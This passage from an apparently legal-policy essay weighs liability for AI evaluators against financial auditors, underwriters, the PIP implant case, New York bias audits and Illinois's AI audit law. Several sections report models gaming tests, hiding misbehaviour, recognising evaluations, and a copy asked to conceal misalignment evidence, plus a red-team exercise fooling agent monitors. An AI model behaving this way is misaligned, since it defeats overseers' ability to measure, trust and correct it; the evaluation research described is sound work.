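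Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a similar change for AI. Leading companies would each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Evaluators who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period. The proposal also includes a protected channel for evaluators to report interference.

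The proposal covers assignment and payment, and it would stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator or dropping a strict one. It has no clear counterpart to the repeat measurements, which may have produced much of the effect in Gujarat. The fund could add them by sending a sample of models to a second evaluator. The fund would also have to resist pressure from the companies that finance it, and it might have few evaluators to choose from. If only two organisations could test for a certain danger, rotation would send the developer back and forth between them.

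Koivula and Tlaie also worry that evaluators' staff may hold shares in AI companies they used to work for, or hope to work for one later. A fund that paid their salaries would not remove those interests, so it would need rules about shareholdings and future jobs. It would also need a way to make developers cooperate. A factory in Gujarat that disliked its assigned auditor was still legally required to be audited, but an AI developer taking part voluntarily could turn the fund's evaluator away.

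## Is there a defined wrong, and can evaluators detect it?

The auditors in Gujarat measured smoke against a legal limit, so a plant that exceeded it had broken the law. Gatekeeper liability for AI needs a similar legal standard, because if the developer has breached no legal duty, the evaluator had no wrong to prevent.

### What would count as the wrong?

For a financial auditor, the wrong is fairly clear. A listed company that seriously misstates its profits has usually broken the law, even if no investor has lost money yet. The auditor and the company also know in advance which accounting rules apply.

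A dangerous capability is different, because developers openly release models that have one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and OpenAI launched them with safeguards it considered sufficient. An evaluator that found the same abilities would only have confirmed what OpenAI had already published. Releasing such a model with careless safeguards might be unlawful, but a court would normally decide that only after someone had been harmed.

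A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, is not usually unlawful in itself either. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and sometimes concealed misbehaviour. Victims could still use such a finding as evidence that the developer was careless.

A breach of the developer's own safety policy comes closer to a false financial statement, because the policy sets out in advance what the company will do. But a company can generally ignore an internal policy without breaking the law, unless a statute or a contract makes the policy binding. The company takes a bigger legal risk if it tells customers or investors that it followed the policy when it did not. The wrong is then the false statement, which laws against fraud or deceptive commercial practices may cover.

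| What an evaluator might find | Unlawful in itself? | What it may be evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| A false financial statement | Usually, if the error is large enough to matter | Fraud or poor controls |
| A dangerous capability | Usually not | A need for strong safeguards |
| A misaligned model | Usually not | A danger the developer should have dealt with |
| A breach of the developer's own safety policy | Only if something makes the policy binding | Carelessness |
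| A false public claim about safety testing | Often | Deception, or poor record-keeping |

If the wrong is careless release, an evaluator has to predict how a court would later judge another company's precautions. A financial auditor has an easier job because it can compare the accounts with existing rules.

### Are the standards too unsettled?

Langenbucher thinks AI standards are too unsettled for strict liability. Financial auditors work with terms that have fairly settled meanings, such as "materiality" (whether an error is big enough to affect investors' decisions) and "going concern" (whether a company can stay in business). AI researchers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. Much of an AI gatekeeper's work is prediction, and the benchmark for a correct prediction may emerge only afterwards. Under strict liability, the gatekeeper could be held liable for failing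 a standard that nobody had set when it did the work.

She also argues that AI gatekeepers see too little information. Economists usually defend strict liability by arguing that it falls on the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply. A gatekeeper that sees only the material for one narrow question is unlikely to be that party.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes similar problems, including a lack of standard audit tools and metrics. It also finds that developers often treat record-keeping as slow and optional, which makes it hard for an auditor to reconstruct what the company did.

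Langenbucher's examples come mostly from compliance, but safety evaluators have the same trouble with words like "deception". Suppose a model finishes a task and leaves a known problem out of its summary. Competent evaluators might disagree about whether this is concealment or a bad summary.

Her argument is much weaker for narrow factual claims, which an evaluator could check without a definition of safety. Suppose a system card states that the developer ran a biology test on the final version of a model before release. An evaluator could check whether the developer ran the test, when, and on which version. It could also check whether the developer ran the test five times and published only the best result.

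Strict liability might be workable here. A court would only need to decide whether the certified claim was true, and the evaluator could estimate its risk because it chose what to certify. But the evaluator would still need the developer's records, which the developer could forge, and that is a reason to prefer negligence. A true claim could also be nearly worthless, since a developer can run a weak test exactly as it described.

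The scandal over PIP, a French manufacturer of breast implants, shows that even when a fact can be checked, it may not settle who is liable. PIP filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's conformity with EU rules, and a claimant argued that TÜV could have uncovered the fraud by reading PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

In 2017 the EU's highest court held that TÜV had no general duty to read those records, examine the implants or visit unannounced, and left liability to national law. As Langenbucher recounts, Germany's Federal Court of Justice found that TÜV had met its obligations, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. The EU has since required unannounced visits. An AI law that relied on evaluators would have to specify which records they must check, or courts could disagree about whether an evaluator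 should have checked a particular record.

Some of what evaluators review is written argument, which is neither a simple fact nor a broad judgment about safety. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in the ways its review anticipated. Such a review can improve an argument, but it would be a poor basis for strict liability, because an argument can be weak without containing a false statement.

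### How much do evaluators see?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed the field as of December 2025, found that most evaluators had only the access of ordinary users. Most of those with more access could send a model inputs and read its outputs but could not examine its internal workings. Most assessments covered a model at one point in time, and developers often updated their systems without giving evaluators a chance to retest them. Evaluators paid much less attention to how the companies made decisions.

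A few evaluators had better access in 2026. For its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without some of the usual safeguards) and the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about its main safety claims. But OpenAI had to approve METR's post and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

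Evaluators with deeper access can find problems that testing a model from outside would miss. In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat. But a test of the model alone would have revealed neither the weakness nor the reason for reassurance.

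### Models that recognise a test

Even an evaluator with good access may get misleading results if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo gave it as the reason for treating Claude Opus 4.6's good behaviour as weak evidence.

In August 2026 Transluce reported a related experiment in which it gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The average effect was small, according to Krywko, but when the user appeared to work at an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer did. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said of the problem, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

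Researchers disagree about how much testing can still establish. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. Both could be right, because researchers may have good evidence about today's models and still be losing the means to get it for later ones.

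One response is to observe a model when it does not suspect a test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, favours this approach. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use can't reveal a new problem before it occurs. This seriously limits a gatekeeper, which has to find a danger before it causes harm.

OpenAI's monitoring uncovered incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, including attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found their detection somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches such incidents would probably catch worse ones too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary pre-release testing cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's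 internal systems.

A bad result is therefore much more informative than a good one. This is awkward for gatekeeper liability, which would mostly punish evaluators for good results that turn out to be wrong.

### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had difficulty even with a measurement that did not depend on the model's intentions. It tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes this as how long a person would need for tasks the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

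The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In some attempts, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts:

| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
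|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a drawback. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

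METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Seven months earlier, it had estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range was less than five times the bottom, whereas for GPT-5.6 Sol the scoring rule alone changed the estimate more than twentyfold.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this judgment partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied.

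Suppose a law banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under the other two. If the model later caused harm, a court could hardly call an evaluator careless for using the usual rule, but it might reasonably do so if the evaluator had never looked for cheating. Such an evaluator could have reported a horizon of more than 270 hours without noticing anything wrong.

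### Four levels of assurance

Courts could more easily judge an evaluator's care if they knew how thorough its work was supposed to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Each level adds to the access provided by the one below.

| Level | Time | Access | What it could establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outside testing of several versions of a model, with some internal documents | Standard tests reveal no dangerous ability, and the documents show no glaring gaps | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
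| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, safety records and staff interviews | The developer ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with authority to examine any process or decision | The developer has no major undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves collusion or compromised monitoring |
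| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The developer is complying even if it has tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice at the time as AAL-1, including METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage risk report. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in it. They were much less certain about AAL-3 and AAL-4, which they thought might be ready in 2027. Several of them have an interest in the idea because they work for evaluators that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce.

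OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 have some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews, but each covers only part of what OpenAI does.

#### What would detection cost?

Audits would cost little by the standards of large developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 might cost several million dollars a year. The common fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed could probably pay for any of these, but a small developer might struggle to afford even an AAL-1 audit.

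Developers would also face burdens that these estimates may not capture. Their staff would have to answer questions and prepare records, and every outsider with deep access creates another way for secrets to leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators could handle the most sensitive material on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. That would reduce the risk of theft, but it would also make it easier for the developer to watch the evaluators.

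Evaluators therefore seem able to meet Kraakman's requirement of detection "at reasonable cost" for the checks in AAL-1 and much of AAL-2. Cost estimates are of limited use for the higher levels because some of the necessary methods do not yet exist.

#### Could the levels define reasonable care?

A court could use the levels as a benchmark for negligence. An evaluator that agreed to an AAL-2 audit would be liable if it failed to check whether the developer had run its tests as described, but not if it missed a carefully hidden training run. Evaluators could then estimate their risk in advance. They would also have a reason to offer only AAL-1 audits, so a law would probably have to set a minimum level.

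It would also need to say how long an evaluator's conclusion remains valid. Developers change their models often, and Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Otherwise an evaluator could face a claim over a version of the model it never saw.

### Which failures would liability help find?

Liability works best where an evaluator can find a problem by doing more of what it already knows how to do. In a hypothetical example, there is a 5% chance that a developer's claim about a safety test is false, and an evaluator that certifies a false claim must pay $10 million. If the evaluator certifies the claim without checking it, its expected liability is $500,000. If it spends $50,000 on checking the logs and catches 90% of false claims, its expected liability falls to $50,000. The $450,000 reduction is more than the check costs, so a profit-seeking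 evaluator would do it.

Several failures fit this pattern when the evaluator has access to the records. It could find that the developer skipped a test, published only its best results, tested a different version from the one it released, or ignored its own release procedure. It could also detect cheating if it read the model's work instead of only recording the score.

Gatekeeper liability fits less well when a model's abilities are hard to draw out. An evaluator that spends longer on a model will often find more, but nobody can say when it has done enough. Liability would encourage more testing, and some of the extra work would be wasted.

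Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency that it suppresses whenever it detects signs of a test, and that missing it would again cost the evaluator $10 million. Standard tests catch the tendency 10% of the time, which leaves an expected liability of $450,000. Another $1 million of testing raises the detection rate to 15%, but this reduces the expected liability by only $25,000, so the evaluator would not pay for it. Under strict liability, the evaluator would do better to raise its fee, narrow its opinion or turn down the work. Under negligence, it would run the tests that other competent evaluators run, and these would usually miss the tendency.

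Evaluators also have trouble detecting deliberate deception by a developer. An AAL-2 audit might expose a clumsy lie, but no method now in use would reliably find a secret training run or well-forged records. Holding evaluators liable for missing these would not give them a way to find them, although it might encourage some to invest in better methods.

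## How do gatekeepers that the law requires compare?

Other gatekeepers also have clients who hide things from them, but some have legal backing that AI evaluators lack. This section compares four: the auditor of a listed company, the underwriter of a share offering, the body that certified PIP's breast implants, and the auditors of hiring software in New York City. The comparison covers who must use the gatekeeper, what a refusal blocks, who chooses the gatekeeper, whether the client can replace it, and what it is liable for.

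### The auditor of a listed company

A company listed in the United States must file audited accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every year. If the auditor is satisfied, it gives a "clean" opinion, which states that the accounts present the company's finances fairly. If it thinks the accounts are seriously wrong, or can't get enough evidence to decide, it refuses to give a clean opinion. The SEC will then generally treat the filing as deficient. The company can keep operating, but it will struggle to sell new shares to the public, its lenders may be entitled to call in their loans, and the stock exchange may eventually remove its shares.

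An auditor can also resign, and the company must then announce the resignation within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor over accounting. The company must also ask for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with its account. It can hire a new auditor, but the new auditor and the company's investors can read the letter. AI developers generally have no such duties when they stop working with an evaluator.

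A gatekeeper's refusal can have serious effects. In June 2020 the audit firm EY refused to sign the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion of the company's cash existed. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. The missing money would probably have ruined Wirecard anyway, but the refusal triggered the collapse. It also came very late, after EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years.

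#### Why Enron's auditor kept signing

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, shortly after admitting that it had overstated several years' profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other work. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. The law required Enron to have an auditor, which gave Andersen power over the company, but Andersen didn't use that power in time.

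Coffee calls Enron "maddeningly idiosyncratic" and warns against drawing general lessons from it alone. He relies more on a wider trend during the 1990s, when the expected cost of liability fell for gatekeepers that went along with managers' misbehaviour, while their potential gains rose. Court rulings and legislation had made auditors harder to sue, and audit firms were selling their clients more consulting. Over the same period, more companies had to correct accounts that their auditors had approved.

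This is some evidence that liability affects how auditors behave. But the threat of lawsuits weakened at the same time as the rewards for pleasing clients grew, so the trend can't show how much each contributed.

Andersen's collapse suggests that even a very large penalty may not be enough to deter misconduct. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, when little of the firm remained. Kraakman thought large audit firms would be hard to corrupt because their partners share liability. But the Andersen partners who worked for Enron had much to gain personally from keeping the client, while the whole firm bore the risk.

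#### How lawmakers responded

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. As Langenbucher describes it, the Act created a public board to supervise auditors, gave control over them to a committee of the client's board of directors, and barred them from selling various consulting services to the companies they audit. It did not fundamentally change auditors' liability.

Germany increased auditors' liability after Wirecard, but only towards the company that hires them. It raised the caps on damages, removed them for gross negligence, and gave investors no new right to sue.

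One reason for this caution is that many people rely on a company's accounts. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against exposing auditors to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". An AI evaluator's liability could be even harder to estimate, because a dangerous model could harm people who had never heard of the developer.

Some frauds would defeat even a careful auditor. Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), gives the example of Aurora Foods, whose managers allegedly fooled their auditors by disabling the accounting software and keeping a second set of books. He thinks uncovering this would have been so expensive that society would have gained almost nothing from the search, or from a later lawsuit over whether the auditors should have searched.

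### The underwriter of a share offering

An underwriter is usually an investment bank that buys new shares from a company and sells them to investors. US law does not require a company to use one, and Langenbucher classes investment banks as optional gatekeepers. Spotify listed its shares in 2018 without a traditional underwriter. But a company that wants to raise a large sum from the public usually needs a bank's customers and reputation, so a bank that withdraws can delay or stop the offering. The company may try another bank, but that bank will want to know why the first one left.

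Underwriters face much heavier formal liability than auditors do for their yearly audits. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies to the registration statement, the main disclosure document for an offering. If it contained a serious error or left out something important, investors can sue the underwriter without showing that the underwriter lied or was careless. The company that issued the shares is also liable and has almost no defence.

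The underwriter has a due diligence defence if it can prove that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. It can usually rely on the auditor for the audited accounts unless it had reason to doubt them. The Act caps each underwriter's damages at the total price of the shares it underwrote and sold to the public.

Section 11 therefore resembles a negligence rule in which the gatekeeper has to prove it was careful. The closest equivalent for AI would be an evaluator that vouched for a developer's system card and was liable for any false statement in it. The evaluator would have to keep good records of its tests.

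#### Who really pays?

Partnoy wrote in 2001 that underwriters rarely paid damages for securities fraud, partly because the issuing companies generally agreed to cover the underwriters' losses. AI developers could weaken evaluators' liability in the same way.

He also argues that the due diligence defence encourages gatekeepers to spend heavily on work that will protect them in court, and that the two sides then spend more money disputing whether that work was good enough. In his view, gatekeepers often lack the time and resources to investigate properly, and were missing fraud in a growing number of cases.

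Partnoy would abolish the defence and make gatekeepers strictly liable for a share of whatever the issuing company pays to investors. Each gatekeeper would negotiate its percentage in advance and disclose it. The law would set a minimum, such as the gatekeeper's fee or 1% to 5% of the company's liability. If a bank had agreed to 10% and the company paid $200 million to settle a lawsuit, the bank would owe $20 million, however careful it had been.

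Partnoy's rule would make an evaluator's liability easier to predict, but it would work poorly for AI catastrophes. In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion in assets releases a model that causes $1 trillion in damage. If the developer paid out everything it had, the evaluator's 10% share would be $10 billion, which no existing evaluator could afford. If the developer instead went bankrupt and its other creditors took nearly everything, victims might receive very little from it, and the evaluator would owe only a tenth of that amount. The rule would work best for harms that the developer could pay for in full, where gatekeeper liability is least necessary.

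### The body that certified PIP's implants

Manufacturers could not lawfully sell breast implants in the EU without a certificate from a notified body, an organisation accredited to check products against EU rules. The implant manufacturer PIP hired TÜV Rheinland under a private contract. PIP could have hired another notified body, whose certificate would have been just as valid.

TÜV examined PIP's quality system and the documents describing the implants' design. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, but did not inspect PIP's business records or test the implants. PIP's paperwork described medical-grade silicone, so TÜV certified a product that differed from many of the implants the factory made. An AI evaluator would face a similar risk if a developer gave it one version of a model and released another.

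PIP collapsed after the fraud came to light in 2010, and its insurance covered only harm in France. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a challenge to that limit based on the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality. Women elsewhere therefore had strong reasons to sue TÜV, which was still solvent.

#### What did TÜV have to do?

A German woman who had her implants removed sued TÜV for damages. Her case led to a 2017 ruling by the EU court that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job.

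The court also accepted that the notified body's role was to protect patients, but this did not automatically give patients a right to damages. National law would decide whether they had one. Langenbucher explains that it could not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them impossible in practice.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice cleared TÜV, ruling that it could rely on the documents PIP had supplied. The French courts reached the opposite result after conflicting rulings. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court disagreed in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. The eventual finding of negligence made compensation possible for thousands of women.

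Product liability law did not help the claimants against TÜV, because it applies to manufacturers and TÜV was not one. Langenbucher notes that Germany's Federal Court of Justice later held that patients have no claim under the contract between a manufacturer and a notified body, but may have one in tort (the law of civil wrongs), depending on the facts.

TÜV could keep PIP's implants off the market by refusing a certificate, but the courts took years to decide how thoroughly it should have checked PIP before granting one. Their answer came too late to influence what TÜV did at PIP's factory. If TÜV had known beforehand that it would be liable for relying on PIP's paperwork, it would have had a strong reason to visit unannounced or check the invoices.

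### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8 (0.4 ÷ 0.5). American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

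Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no passing score. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the result. Under this law, an employer may therefore keep using a tool that does terribly in its audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor could withhold only the audit, and the employer could then hire another auditor.

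#### The missing audits

Early evidence suggested that very few employers had published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the tool. Of the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

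The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether it is covered, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Their sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other employers may behave differently.

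Some covered employers do seem to have hidden their results. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues suggest this may be because a bad result could help someone sue for discrimination.

The penalties are small in comparison. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer with a single continuing violation would pay at most $547,500 a year. To use invented figures, suppose an employer that hides a bad audit has a 2% chance of being fined the maximum, while publishing the audit creates a 5% chance of a $5 million discrimination claim. The expected cost would be about $11,000 for hiding the audit and $250,000 for publishing it. With these figures, the chance of the maximum fine would have to exceed about 46% before publishing became cheaper.

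#### What happened later

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. The reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track job applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law. The law requires an audit every year, but only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

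The published audits were often of little use. In 83% of them, the auditor lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. Some auditors had used a random-number function to generate scores for fake applicants, which doesn't show how a tool treats real people. Gerchick and colleagues also found that an auditor that gave tools passing marks had never published a failing one.

In 53% of the published audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, an unfavorable result. Almost all the employers with a second report kept the same auditor. This is weak evidence that employers will stay with a strict auditor, because a bad result had no direct legal consequence. They therefore had little reason to look for a more lenient one.

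Enforcement was weak for at least the first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance.

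An IT provider's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives some of the Comptroller's figures. The department had received two complaints in two years. When it reviewed 32 companies, it found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The lack of complaints is unsurprising, because rejected applicants can rarely tell whether software played a part in the decision, let alone how much weight the employer gave it.

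The city's enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), published in late November, reports that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It is too early to know whether more employers will publish audits as a result.

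In December 2025, New York State changed its law to expressly allow discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. This gives employers more reason to find out whether their software is biased, but also more reason to keep a bad result private.

### What a legal mandate adds

A mandate gives a gatekeeper power only if the client loses more by going without the gatekeeper than by complying. The SEC and the stock exchange can see immediately when a listed company has failed to file proper accounts, and both can act. New York employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit, and for years they faced almost no risk of a penalty. An AI law that let developers decide whether their models were dangerous enough to need testing could fail in the same way.

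Even well-enforced mandates differ in what the gatekeeper has to approve. A financial auditor must form a view on whether the accounts are fair, while a New York bias auditor only has to report some numbers. If a law only required developers to have their models tested, a developer could publish a report showing serious dangers, release the model the same day, and still comply.

A legal requirement to use a gatekeeper also doesn't make the gatekeeper independent. Clients choose and pay all four of these gatekeepers, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to its directors, so the choice stays within the company.

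Whether the law requires a gatekeeper is a separate matter from how liable the gatekeeper is. Underwriters face strict rules on liability although no law requires companies to hire them, while New York City's law created a market for bias auditors but imposes no special liability on them. If the city had made those auditors strictly liable for discrimination by the tools they audited, they would have charged more or taken fewer clients. Employers that had never commissioned an audit would have been unaffected, and others would have had one more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

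Today's AI evaluators have neither a general mandate nor a special liability rule, as the table shows.

| Gatekeeper | Who must use it? | What does a refusal block? | Who chooses it? | Can the client replace it? | What is it liable for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a listed company | Every listed company | Valid annual accounts, and so easy access to public investors | The company (in the US, a committee of its board) | Yes, but a US company must disclose the change | Mainly carelessness towards the company; investors find it harder to sue |
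| Underwriter | Nobody by law, but most companies raising large sums from the public need one | The offering, unless another bank takes it on | The company issuing the shares | Yes | Errors in the registration statement, unless it proves due diligence; the issuer often covers the cost |
| Notified body for breast implants | Every manufacturer selling them in the EU | Lawful sale in the EU | The manufacturer | Yes, with another notified body | Depends on national law |
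| New York bias auditor | Employers using covered tools, though each judges whether it is covered | Lawful use of the tool, but a bad result blocks nothing | The employer | Yes | No special liability; the fines fall on employers |
| AI evaluator today | Usually nobody | An endorsement or specialist help | The developer | Yes, though few have comparable skills | No special liability; ordinary contract and negligence law |

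## Do AI laws make evaluators hard to avoid?

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the similar laws in California and New York. Some developers will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny altogether. But auditors will still have little power if developers can choose lenient ones, ignore their findings, or stay outside the law's scope.

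### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Each must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with this and related duties.

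The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models, but no state body has to approve the choice. The Act also doesn't require a developer to disclose its auditor's resignation, as American rules require of listed companies. A developer that disliked its 2028 audit could hire a different auditor for 2029, though outsiders might notice because the auditor's report must list the people who worked on it.

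Auditors will have better access than most evaluators have now. The developer must show them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, but it may require them to read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

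The Act lets a developer deploy a model while an audit is under way, or just after an auditor has found serious violations. By the time it deploys a new model, the developer must publish a transparency report that describes the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing the model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could report that and still release the model.

The audit still gives the auditor some leverage, because the Act makes a developer's own safety framework binding. A developer that violates its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violating the framework is therefore a defined wrong, which gatekeeper liability needs. If a developer promised in its framework not to release any model without a certain biology test, an auditor could check whether the developer ran the test, and the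 attorney general could sue if it had not.

However, the penalty is small. In the earlier example, delaying a model for two months would cost a developer $400 million. If its framework required the delay, the developer could save that amount by breaking the framework and risking a first penalty of $1 million. The developer could also change the framework. It would have to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but the model could be on sale by then.

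The Act does set one condition for operating lawfully. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate an advanced model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details, not whether its models are safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The Illinois Act does not make auditors liable for harm they fail to prevent. Its civil penalties apply to developers, and it gives victims no new right to sue. It leaves existing legal rights in place, so a victim could still try to sue an auditor for negligence.

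### Auditing a company and approving a model

An annual audit examines a company's past conduct, while an approval requirement keeps a particular model off the market until an evaluator agrees to its release. Suppose a developer releases a model in March without a test that its framework requires, and its auditor discovers this in December. The audit might lead to a penalty and improve the next release, but people would already have been using the first model for nine months. If the law had required the auditor's approval before release, the auditor could have insisted on the test.

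But an audit of a company can cover things an approval requirement would miss. The framework Illinois requires must address risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including a model evading the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. A rule about release would not have covered the prototype in the Hugging Face incident, but an auditor in Illinois could have asked whether OpenAI followed its own rules while testing it.

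The auditor would check compliance, though, and a developer can comply with a weak framework. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a framework allowed internal cybersecurity tests to continue after agents had escaped their limits, the auditor could criticise the company's controls but might still have to report that the company had followed its framework.
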